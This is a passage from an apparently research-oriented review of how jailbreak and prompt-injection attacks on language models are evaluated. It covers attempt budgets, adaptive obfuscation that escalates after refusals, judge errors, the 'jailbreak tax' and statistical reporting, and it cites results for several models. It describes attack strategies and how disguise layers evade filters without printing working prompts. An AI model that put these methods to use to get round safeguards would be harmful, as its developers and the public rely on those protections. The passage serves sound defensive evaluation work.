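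The adaptive run also differs in how it uses the judge. Llama Guard 4 determines whether the attack continues and also scores the final result, so the run ends the first time it classifies a response as unsafe, rightly or wrongly. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, a request that never truly succeeds would have a 5% chance of counting as a success after one attempt and a 19% chance after four. The problem doesn't seem severe here. Two people who labelled Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses to HarmBench put the success rate at 87% and 96%, compared with about 91% from Llama Guard 4. Scoring the results with a second judge that didn't steer the attack would still make the comparison cleaner.

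A fair test would give every version four attempts per request, with the same judge and stopping rule. It would compare the adaptive version with one that makes all four attempts at the best fixed level and one that tries each level once in a set order. The set-order version is needed because an attack can try several levels without using feedback. The adaptive version would have to beat both to show that responding to the model helps. The fixed-level attempts would also need fresh decoys or images, or a temperature above zero, so that they weren't copies of one another.

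### When adaptive difficulty would still win

Staying at the best level works well in the example because every request has the same best level. Suppose instead that half of the requests succeed 60% of the time at level 2 but never at level 3, because the model can't decode them there. The other half succeed 60% of the time at level 3 but never at level 2, where the model always refuses them.

| Strategy, four attempts | Success rate |
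|---|---|
| All at level 2 (or all at level 3) | 49% |
| Two at each level | 84% |
| Start at level 2, move to level 3 after a refusal | 96% |

Two attempts at each level do much better than four at a single level, even without feedback. Feedback adds another 12 points, because the attacker can move up after a refusal and stay at the same level after any other failure. A judge that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" would remove this advantage, because the attacker couldn't tell refusals from other failures.

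Adaptive difficulty can also help when the attacker doesn't know the best level. In the first example, an attacker who picks one of the four levels at random and makes all four attempts there succeeds 65% of the time on average, while one who tries each level once succeeds 72% of the time. An attacker can find the best level by testing on other requests first, but an evaluator should count those attempts too, or at least report them.

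The most effective difficulty level can differ between models, as it does for Janus-Pro and BAGEL. *AJF* (2025) chooses the difficulty once for each model, based on how well the model understands encoded text. Models that understand it well get an extra layer of encryption on the response. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) adjusts the difficulty during the attack, using the target's responses to look for a combination of ciphers that hides the request without confusing the model. Setting the level once per model is simpler and needs no feedback on individual requests. It should work just as well unless the best level varies a lot between requests to the same model.

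Even an attack with no difficulty setting may search over difficulty by accident. *Babel* (2026) applies this idea to Best-of-N, which scrambles each request at random. It assumes that the amount of obfuscation follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that an attempt succeeds if the amount falls between a lower limit a and an upper limit b:

p = Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)

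Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The model recognises the request when obfuscation is below a, and can't read it when obfuscation is above b. If μ = 0, σ = 1, a = 1.5 and b = 2.5, then p is 6%, and at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 71% of the time. If the attacker raised the average obfuscation to 2, the middle of the range, p would be 38%, and at least one of five attempts would succeed 91% of the time.

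*Babel*'s predicted curves resemble those that Hughes and colleagues measured for Best-of-N. This is weak support for the idea of a range, because the Beta distribution and the trap model produce similar curves without one. A better test would measure how scrambled the successful prompts were and whether success falls off on both sides of the range.

### How complex are real jailbreaks?

Difficulty levels matter less for everyday misuse if real attackers don't use elaborate disguises. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied this in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, using a sample of about 104,000 conversations from a collection of 2.2 million. The collection came from public chatbots, a site for sharing chats and two hacking contests. They compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on 12 measures, including length,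 variety of vocabulary, readability and how easily the text compresses.

They found almost no difference between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. They measured it with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random jailbreak scores higher than a random ordinary conversation minus the chance that it scores lower. Over 36 comparisons it averaged 0.016, where 0 means no difference and 1 means jailbreaks always score higher. The largest value was 0.20, for length, so a successful jailbreak is longer than an ordinary conversation about 60% of the time. Users' messages also didn't become noticeably more complex over time.

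Creo and colleagues suggest that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks get in practice, but their definition of a jailbreak makes this hard to conclude. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic classifier rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's were. An exchange of insults could therefore count as a jailbreak, while an encoded harmful request would probably be rated as non-toxic and count as an ordinary conversation. The study could have missed disguised requests that would have raised the average complexity.

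Skilled attackers do use complex disguises. Most of the 28 jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues collected came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and about two-thirds of them used ciphers. The simple attacks in public chat logs are a reasonable guide to what most users try, but an evaluator worried about a few determined experts should also test the harder levels.

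## What should count as a success when an attacker has many tries?

Most of the success rates reported so far count a request as broken if at least one attempt produces a harmful response. Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires the attack to work repeatedly or the response to be useful. With hundreds of attempts, the same model can look completely broken under the first standard and fairly safe under a stricter one.

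### One success or a reliable one

An attacker who can keep trying and can recognise a usable answer needs only one harmful response. For example, someone who wants malware can run each version the model writes and discard the ones that fail. Hughes and colleagues used this standard for Best-of-N, and they also counted incomplete answers that were relevant to the request, because people could misuse even small pieces of harmful information.

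Reliability matters more when the attacker can't easily try again. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page may get only one chance against each visitor's AI agent. People who share a jailbreak or build a tool on it also need it to work most of the time.

How useful a response must be to count as a success depends on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and specific, whereas a harassing message does damage as soon as someone sends it. A test set that includes both may need more than one definition of success.

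If attempts are independent, all k of them succeed with probability p^k. With ten attempts, this standard gives very different results from counting a single success:

| Success probability per attempt | At least one of 10 succeeds | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 97% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

The stricter standard can make a serious weakness look harmless. A prompt that works 30% of the time almost never works ten times in a row, but an attacker using it needs only 3.3 attempts on average to get a harmful response. Reporting p, the success rate per attempt, would be more informative than either column.

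### False positives add up

A judge makes a false positive when it counts a safe response as a success. If it does this with probability f on each safe response, and its errors are independent, a request that the model always refuses will still count as broken after k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a judge wrongly counts 0.5% of safe responses as successful attacks, it will mark about 39% of requests as successes after 100 attempts each, even when the model refuses every time. After 1,000 attempts, the share is over 99%.

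Missed successes distort the results much less, because the judge may detect a later one. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the judge misses half of the successes. After 100 attempts, the judge will have detected at least one success on 92% of requests, compared with 99% for a perfect judge. An evaluator who plans many attempts should therefore prefer a strict judge to a lenient one, even if the strict judge misses more successes.

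Assuming that the judge's errors are independent across attempts is too pessimistic for some models. If a model always gives the same short refusal and the judge always classifies it correctly, more attempts add no false positives. False positives are more likely when an attack produces many odd or garbled responses, which random changes to the text and high temperatures can cause.

The judge's false-positive rate must be about 0.05% or less to keep false successes below 5% of the requests that the model refuses on all 100 attempts. Confirming that rate would take around 6,000 labelled safe responses with no errors by the judge. Having people read only the responses that the judge flags takes much less work.

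Hughes and colleagues did this for Best-of-N. They also automatically excluded responses of 50 words or fewer, responses that barely differed from the request, and those in which the model was evidently trying to decode the scrambled text. But their search stopped at the first response that passed these checks. If a reviewer then rejected that response, the request counted as a failure, even though a later attempt might have worked. The researchers say this is why the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seem to level off at large budgets. Resuming the search after each rejection would avoid the problem.

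Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described the same problem in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. A model can keep writing versions of a program until one passes a set of tests, but if some incorrect programs also pass, writing more versions doesn't make the accepted one more likely to be correct.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues measured how much judge errors affect jailbreak evaluations in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). People labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from five kinds of attack on four open models. On a balanced subset, four other judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate, but it had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed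 as harmful.

The near-chance accuracy was measured only on responses the first judge had flagged, so the sample left out the clear refusals that judge had rejected. The result is still worrying, because reported success rates are calculated from flagged responses.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged responses are real successes and the errors are independent, one flagged response has a 30% chance of being real, while five have an 83% chance of including at least one real success. But on some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong, so all five flags can result from the same mistake. Because judges can share errors, adding more of them is no substitute for having people check a sample.

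### Two equally safe models, two different scores

Judge errors can also distort a comparison when each request gets only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

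In their example, attacks succeed against two models exactly half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The attack success rates still come out at 0.60 and 0.46. The error rates below follow from those figures:

| | True success rate (α) | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |

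The judge is too lenient with the first model and too strict with the second, and its overall accuracy doesn't show this. A larger test set would only make the false 14-point gap look more certain.

The numbers are hypothetical, but judges' error rates do differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks. Adding nonsense strings to a prompt may lead a model to make things up, and common judges sometimes count such answers as successes.

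An evaluator who knows the error rates can work backwards to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30/0.60, or 50%, for both models above. The evaluator has to estimate TPR and FPR from human-labelled responses, separately for each model and attack if the rates differ. If the judge is little better than chance, TPR and FPR are almost equal and the estimate is very unstable. With a difference of 0.10 between them, a one-point error in the measured ASR shifts the result by ten points.

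The evaluator also has to apply the correction before combining attempts, because the error rates in the formula are for single responses. The judge with a false-positive rate of 0.5% gave a success rate of 39% after 100 attempts on requests that the model always refused. If its TPR is 90%, putting that best-of-100 figure into the formula gives a "corrected" rate of 43%, although the true rate is zero.

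### What different judges accept

Judges can also disagree because they use different criteria. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. One counted any response without common refusal phrases as a success. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences about harmful and helpful answers. The third was Qwen3-30B, the language model that served as the judge in their repetition test.

In that test, Llama 2 gave 100 responses to each unmodified request. The attack success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the model judge. Keyword matching counted a request as broken if even one of its 100 responses contained no listed refusal phrase. Every request had at least one such response, but some of these were incoherent text containing words from the request.

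The gap was even wider for attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The table shows average success rates on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3-8B.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
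| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Among the eight attacks in the study, translation ranks first under two of the judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses that the classifier's selection method had picked for Vicuna and found that 31 neither refused the request nor helped with it, but only translated it back into English. The model had probably taken translation to be the task.

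The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, so it isn't simply more lenient than the model judge. The model judge may also make errors. Nguyen and colleagues didn't formally validate it, and the same model wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, which could favour those two attacks. But their informal estimate for the Llama 2 test, about 42%, is much closer to the model judge's 50% than to keyword matching's 100%.

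Different model judges can give very different results even with the same instructions. When Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) changed only the judge model in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, the reported success rate of I-GCG, a later version of GCG, ranged from 6% to 88%. In one of their examples, a model asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices instead explained how to investigate a compromised wallet, and this off-topic answer passed as a success.

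Their alternative works back from the response to the request. A language model is given only the response and writes the request it answers, leaving out anything the response merely repeats or refuses. In a separate call, the model writes five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something slightly different. It then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original, or neither. The response counts as a success if the reconstruction is picked in most of the five comparisons.

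This reduced the range for I-GCG from 82 points to 12. The method rarely mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses some harmful answers that are too incomplete to reveal the request. These misses are acceptable when an attacker has many attempts, because false positives accumulate and missed successes mostly don't. The method is less suitable for a one-attempt test, where every miss lowers the reported rate.

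### Testing the same jailbreak again

Successful Best-of-N prompts worked only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. At temperature 1, the rate was about 30% for text prompts, 25% for image prompts and 15% for audio prompts. Text prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but about 15% on the two Gemini models. At temperature 0, most prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

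These prompts would fail a test that required ten successes in a row, but they are still useful to an attacker. A prompt that succeeds 15% of the time produces a harmful response about once every seven attempts, and one that succeeds 46% of the time does so about once every two. Finding a working prompt often took far more attempts.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose including consistency in the definition of success. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges. After an attack produced a jailbreak prompt, they asked the judge for up to ten verdicts and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful".

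Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points, and Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single check overstates success by that amount. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks' ranking did not change, with PAIR still ahead of TAP and Best-of-N.

The judge's temperature, which controls how random its verdicts are, explains the whole drop. At temperature zero, requiring ten verdicts gave the same rates as requiring one. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the rates by 15 to 54 percentage points when all ten verdicts had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell the most, from 86% to 32%.

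This pattern suggests that the judge assessed the same response each time. If the model had written ten new responses, some would probably have been refusals, and the rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. The 12 to 24 points therefore measure how often the judge's verdict changes, not how often a jailbreak works again.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row also rejects many real successes. If the judge recognises a harmful response 95% of the time, that response passes all ten checks only about 60% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the randomness with less computation, but the judge can still make the same mistake every time.

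The researchers also tried a stricter rule during the search for a jailbreak. Normally the search accepts a prompt after one response that the judge calls harmful. Under the stricter rule, the judge had to call all ten responses to the same prompt harmful. This raised the final success rate, measured with ten verdicts, by 12 to 30 points. The limit on candidate prompts stayed the same, so the gain came from rejecting unreliable prompts, although the paper calls the setting a "generation budget". The stricter rule requires more calls to the target model, because every accepted prompt needs at least ten responses.

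The sizes of these effects are uncertain. At least one part of the study used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict could move the rate by ten percentage points. The study also included no leading commercial models.

### When a jailbroken answer is wrong

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals every time and still produce poor answers. The quality of answers to harmful requests is hard to measure, because few evaluators can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and testing them would be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

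They used school maths problems, competition maths and multiple-choice questions about biology. They told some models to refuse a subject and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, so that its ordinary safety training made it refuse. They then attacked the models and checked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

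tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

Accuracy under attack counts only questions the model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of the school maths problems. PAIR's tax was as high as 91%, which implies that only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were right. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP both got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

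Filling the prompt with examples of compliance largely preserved accuracy, as did retraining the model to answer. A simple instruction that cancelled the order to refuse caused no loss of accuracy, so teaching the model to refuse hadn't damaged its abilities. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts.

Harder problems didn't necessarily have a higher tax. On the hardest level of competition maths, PAIR removed more than 80% of Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy and TAP more than 40%, yet both had their highest tax on the much easier school problems. This may be because both attacks rewrite the prompt, which can bury or change details that even an easy problem depends on. The researchers told the helper model in TAP, and in one version of PAIR, not to change the question, but a helper may not always follow this instruction.

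More attempts can make up for a high tax only if the attacker can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose 10% of jailbroken answers are correct, and the attacker's own check accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 25%

This stays at 25% no matter how many answers the attacker generates. Repeated attempts help a great deal with malware because it is easy to test, but an amateur following a chemical procedure may find out that it is wrong only after it fails.

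Developers can't count on the jailbreak tax to protect newer models. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear sign that the tax was smaller for larger models when they compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the tax shrank as the models became more capable. At maximum reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 lost very little accuracy under nearly all of the jailbreaks. Losses tended to persist on questions that needed a lot of reasoning, and they also seemed substantial in a preliminary test of longer, agentic tasks.

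Most of those jailbreaks don't get past the filters on Anthropic's current products, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't mean that attackers can easily use them. But at least one method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, can bypass deployed safeguards with little loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model less useful unless they have tested that model with that jailbreak and task.

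## What a fair comparison must control and report

Evaluators can settle most of these disputes for a given experiment before it starts. In the following invented example, two attacks disguise the same 200 harmful requests at one of four difficulty levels. The fixed attack stays at one level, while the adaptive attack moves to a harder level after a refusal and to an easier one when the model can't decode the request. Its developers say the adaptive attack is better.

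### The claim, the attacker and the budget

The claim that one attack is "better" than another is too vague to test. CAISI complains that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The evaluators therefore write down a falsifiable claim: within 100 attempts per request, the adaptive attack succeeds on more requests against one named model than the fixed attack does at its most effective difficulty level.

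The evaluators describe the attacker, who can only send text and read replies, may start new conversations, and needs one usable answer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking that the requests are suitable, so the evaluators replace any that the model could answer without breaking its developer's rules.

The right test depends on the threat model. In its adaptive prompt-injection tests of Opus 5 in coding and graphical interfaces, Anthropic used attackers optimised on the same scenarios used for scoring. It calls this deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the target system's details and risk detection with every attempt. This approach suits a search for the worst case, but it would overstate how well an attack works on requests it wasn't optimised on.

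The evaluators fix the budget at 100 target calls per request before seeing any results. Refusals and blocked responses count toward this budget, as under Fair-ASR. The evaluators record attacker calls separately.

### Choosing the fixed level on other requests

The fixed attack runs at one difficulty level, and the evaluators shouldn't use the 200 test requests to choose it. If all four levels had a true success rate of 60%, the highest of the four measured rates would still be up to about 3.6 points too high on average, because picking the highest favors levels whose random error was upward.

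The evaluators instead use 50 other requests and make ten attempts on each at every level, or 2,000 target calls in total. The attack succeeds on 10, 19, 25 and 15 of the 50 requests at levels 1 to 4, so they choose level 3. With so few requests, they can't rule out that level 2 is better, and a wrong choice would make the fixed attack look weaker than it is. The best level at ten attempts may also not be the best at 100, but testing that would take ten times as many calls. They publish all four results so that readers can judge the choice.

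The adaptive attack's developers get the same 50 requests and 2,000 calls to tune their rules for changing difficulty level. These requests are separate from the test requests, just as CAISI separated development and test tasks when it built new attacks on AI agents.

Tuning each attack takes ten extra calls per request, averaged over the 200 test requests. These calls would add 10% to a budget of 100 calls but double a budget of ten. The evaluators report them separately from the per-request budget because an attacker could reuse the tuned settings on thousands of other requests.

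### Equal attempts and two judges

Four methods then get 100 attempts on each of the 200 requests:

- **Plain repetition** sends the undisguised request every time.
- **The fixed attack** stays at level 3.
- **The set-order attack** cycles through the four levels and ignores the responses.
- **The adaptive attack** chooses each level from the previous response.

Plain repetition measures the effect of repeated attempts without a disguise, and the set-order attack measures the effect of variety without feedback. All four methods use the same sampling temperature, response limit and system prompt, and every disguised attempt uses a new disguise.

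The model must also stay the same throughout. He and colleagues used dated versions of OpenAI's models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro they used whatever version the provider was serving. Where no dated version exists, evaluators can alternate between the methods so an unannounced update affects all of them equally.

One judge guides the adaptive attack by classifying each response as a refusal, a failure to decode or a harmful answer. A different judge later scores the responses from all four methods without knowing which method produced them. People then check the responses it flags, because false positives accumulate over 100 attempts.

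The search continues after the steering judge marks a response as a success, because stopping on a false positive would leave the request's remaining attempts unused. Running every search to the end takes 80,000 responses. To use fewer, a search could stop once a person has confirmed a success.

A second score can also reveal differences between attacks with similar success rates. He and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses a second time for how specific and convincing they were, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, CodeAttack and TAP had attack success rates of 11% and 12%, but average grades of 0.014 and 0.184. Over 100 requests, CodeAttack's grades add up to 1.4, so its 11 successes averaged at most about 0.13.

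### Logging every attempt

For each attempt, the evaluators save the prompt, the response, the difficulty level, the settings, both judges' verdicts and any sign that a filter blocked the exchange. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because other researchers' logs were not detailed enough. They also found that published code often did not show how researchers had calculated the attack success rate.

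Such a log can help explain a surprising change in success rate. He and colleagues tested a new attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that removing one of the attack's layers of disguise raised the success rate from 46% to 57%. In their records, the share of calls that a filter blocked fell from 40% to 15%, which suggests that the filter had been recognising that layer.

### The winner at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

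These are the invented results for the 200 requests:

| Method | Broken within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Attempts to break half | Never broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 3 (1.5%) | 14 (7%) | 36 (18%) | over 100 | 164 |
| Fixed | 50 (25%) | 94 (47%) | 120 (60%) | 14 | 80 |
| Set order | 26 (13%) | 82 (41%) | 130 (65%) | 20 | 70 |
| Adaptive | 24 (12%) | 90 (45%) | 138 (69%) | 13 | 62 |

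With one attempt, the fixed attack succeeds on twice as many requests as the adaptive attack, which starts at an easy level and has no feedback yet. With ten attempts, their success rates are almost equal, and with 100, the adaptive attack leads by nine percentage points. Someone who chose the budget after seeing this table could report either attack as the stronger one.

Real rankings change in the same way. He et al. averaged the results of eight attacks over five models on JailbreakBench. PAIR ranked last with one attempt, third with five and sixth with 100. Best-of-N was behind TAP at ten attempts, tied with it at 30 and ahead at 50. Only ReNeLLM kept the same rank, placing first at all six budgets they listed.

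The column for breaking half of the requests gives the median number of attempts to first success, counting unbroken requests as more than 100. Leaving those requests out would misleadingly make the fixed attack look twice as fast, with a median of three attempts compared with six for the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack's median is higher partly because it also broke some harder requests, which took more attempts.

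### How certain is the difference?

For a success rate P measured on n requests, the usual 95% interval is

P ± 1.96 · √(P(1 − P)/n)

With P = 60% and n = 200, this gives about ±7 points, so the fixed attack's rate on similar requests is probably between 53% and 67%. The adaptive attack's interval is 63% to 75%. The intervals overlap, so a reader might conclude that the attacks are indistinguishable.

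But both attacks faced the same requests, so the evaluators can use a paired test. McNemar's test counts only the requests on which the attacks disagreed, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the attacks were equally good:

| Attempts | Broken only by fixed | Broken only by adaptive | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 10 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 19 | 15 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 | 0.005 |

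At 100 attempts, there is strong evidence that the adaptive attack succeeds more often. Pairing the results by request gives an interval of 9 ± 6 points for its lead. Treating the two sets of results as if they came from different requests would have given a p-value of about 0.06.

The claim therefore holds, but the experiment doesn't show that feedback was the reason. The adaptive attack succeeded on only eight more requests than the set-order attack. If 16 requests succeeded only under the adaptive attack and eight only under the set-order attack, the p-value for the difference is 0.15. Trying several difficulty levels could by itself account for more than half of the adaptive attack's lead over the fixed attack.

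### Why requests are the unit

The 100 attempts on each request mostly measure how hard that request is and provide very little information about other requests. An analyst who treated all 20,000 attempts per attack as independent would therefore get intervals a tenth as wide as they should be. To halve the width of the correct interval, the evaluators would need 800 requests, because more attempts on the same 200 wouldn't narrow it enough.

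In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 in graphical interfaces, for example, attackers made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. Treating attempts as independent gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.8%. But all 15 successes came from one scenario, and another set of 14 similar scenarios might easily have included none like it, or two. Counting scenarios instead of attempts gives a success rate of one in 14, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 34%.

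Evaluators can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a whole success-budget curve. They draw 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keep all of each request's attempts. They recalculate every attack's curve on this new set, repeat this many times, and take the middle 95% of the results at each budget. He and colleagues did this 2,000 times and used the same resampled requests for every attack, which keeps the comparison paired. Their broad patterns held up, but the intervals of some attacks overlapped, so they warn against reading much into small differences between attacks. A bootstrap can't detect an error that affects many requests at once, such as a judge that is too lenient with one attack.

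The stored-attempts estimator can smooth the curves for plain repetition and the fixed attack. It doesn't suit the adaptive attack, because each attempt depends on the ones before it.

### What zero successes can show

In the invented comparison, 52 requests resisted both main attacks. That doesn't make them unbreakable. Setting the chance that n independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about

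p = 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the chance of success on the next attempt could still be as high as 3% after 100 failures at a fixed level.

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, so the same rule gives the limit mentioned earlier of 3/129, or about 2.3% of similar scenarios. This limit applies to the professional red-teamers Anthropic used, who had ten attempts on each scenario. Dividing by the 1,290 attempts instead would give 0.23%, which is ten times too low for a claim about scenarios.

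The zero also belongs to a particular product setup. As The Decoder points out, it holds only with "auto mode" switched on, a pair of safeguards that look for planted instructions in what the agent reads and block dangerous actions. These are the numbers of scenarios broken when the models used extended thinking:

| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
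| Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

With auto mode, the test can't distinguish these models, since a single scenario could have turned out differently. The safeguards account for much of the improvement, because they also brought Mythos 5 down from 71 to zero.

### A reporting checklist

A reader who wants to check or reuse a comparison needs:

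- the claim, the threat model and where the requests came from
- the model version, system prompt, safeguards and generation settings
- the maximum number of attempts, what counts as one, and the stopping rule
- attacker calls and tuning calls, each listed separately
- how the evaluators chose the difficulty level, with results for every level they tried
- plain repetition at the same budget
- which judge steered the search, which one scored it, and the scoring judge's error rates for each attack and model
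- the success-budget curve, with intervals based on requests
- the median attempts to first success and the number of requests never broken
- how many requests each attack broke that the other didn't
- a log with one line per attempt

The log can leave out the text of prompts and responses that would help real attackers, because verdicts, difficulty levels and attempt numbers are enough to recalculate most results.

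### What standards bodies recommend

Official guidance supports much of this list but barely covers attack budgets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of safeguards, and deals mainly with measuring what models can do.

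The guide's advice still applies here. Evaluators should always score outputs the same way, but how strictly they standardise prompts depends on the question. A prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. This reasoning is close to the argument for adaptive attacks, and it applies to the invented comparison, which uses the same judge and number of attempts but different prompts. The guide also recommends that evaluators record what they changed in each round of tuning, why they changed it, and how it affected the results. Evaluators should check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

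In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In the draft, NIST tells evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to claim more than the benchmark supports, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). NIST also suggests that they consider publishing results for each test item and releasing transcripts (quoted in Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

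The Princeton researchers think the draft should be stricter about repeated trials. The draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want several runs to be a basic requirement, and use five themselves, because a system that always fails on the same tasks needs a different remedy from one that fails unpredictably.

A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common analyses confuse different notions of performance. In the invented comparison, the ±7 points are the uncertainty for similar requests that the attacker might try next. The uncertainty for these exact 200 requests is smaller because it comes only from the randomness of the attempts.

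CAISI's article on agent hijacking gives the closest official advice on attempts. It recommends adaptive attacks, repeated attempts and separate results for each task, but it doesn't set a number of attempts or explain how to compare two attacks that use different amounts of resources.

### One headline number or the whole curve?

Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs in the headline result. He and colleagues want complete success-budget curves because the choice of a single point can reverse a ranking. Gray Swan leads with one-attempt rates, which are easy to compare across dozens of models. *Risk Under Pressure* also uses a single number, the computation needed to make attacks succeed on half of the requests. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose seven measures for attacks, arguing that the success rate doesn't measure qualities such as whether an attack works consistently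 and whether it transfers to other models.

One success rate per model is sometimes enough to compare two models, even if the rates come from different attempt budgets. On the fixed prompt-injection benchmark, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with one attempt and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 within 15. Adding attempts cannot lower either model's cumulative success rate, so Opus 5 has the lower measured rate at every budget from one to 15.

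Two reasonable measures often give conflicting results. In Anthropic's coding test, the share of successful attempts against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41% with safeguards, but the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The differences may be due to chance, but a developer could make the safeguards look helpful or unhelpful by choosing which measure to report.

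Changing the headline metric between reports also makes progress hard to track. Anthropic's earlier browser test gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported the percentage of attacks that worked, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. This figure can't be compared with the Opus 5 result of zero out of 129 scenarios, because the unit of measurement, the attacker and the number of attempts all differ.

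A sensible compromise is to publish the curve and take the headline from a point the evaluators chose in advance. In the invented comparison, the headline would be "69% against 60% within 100 attempts", and the curve would show that the fixed attack does better with only one attempt.
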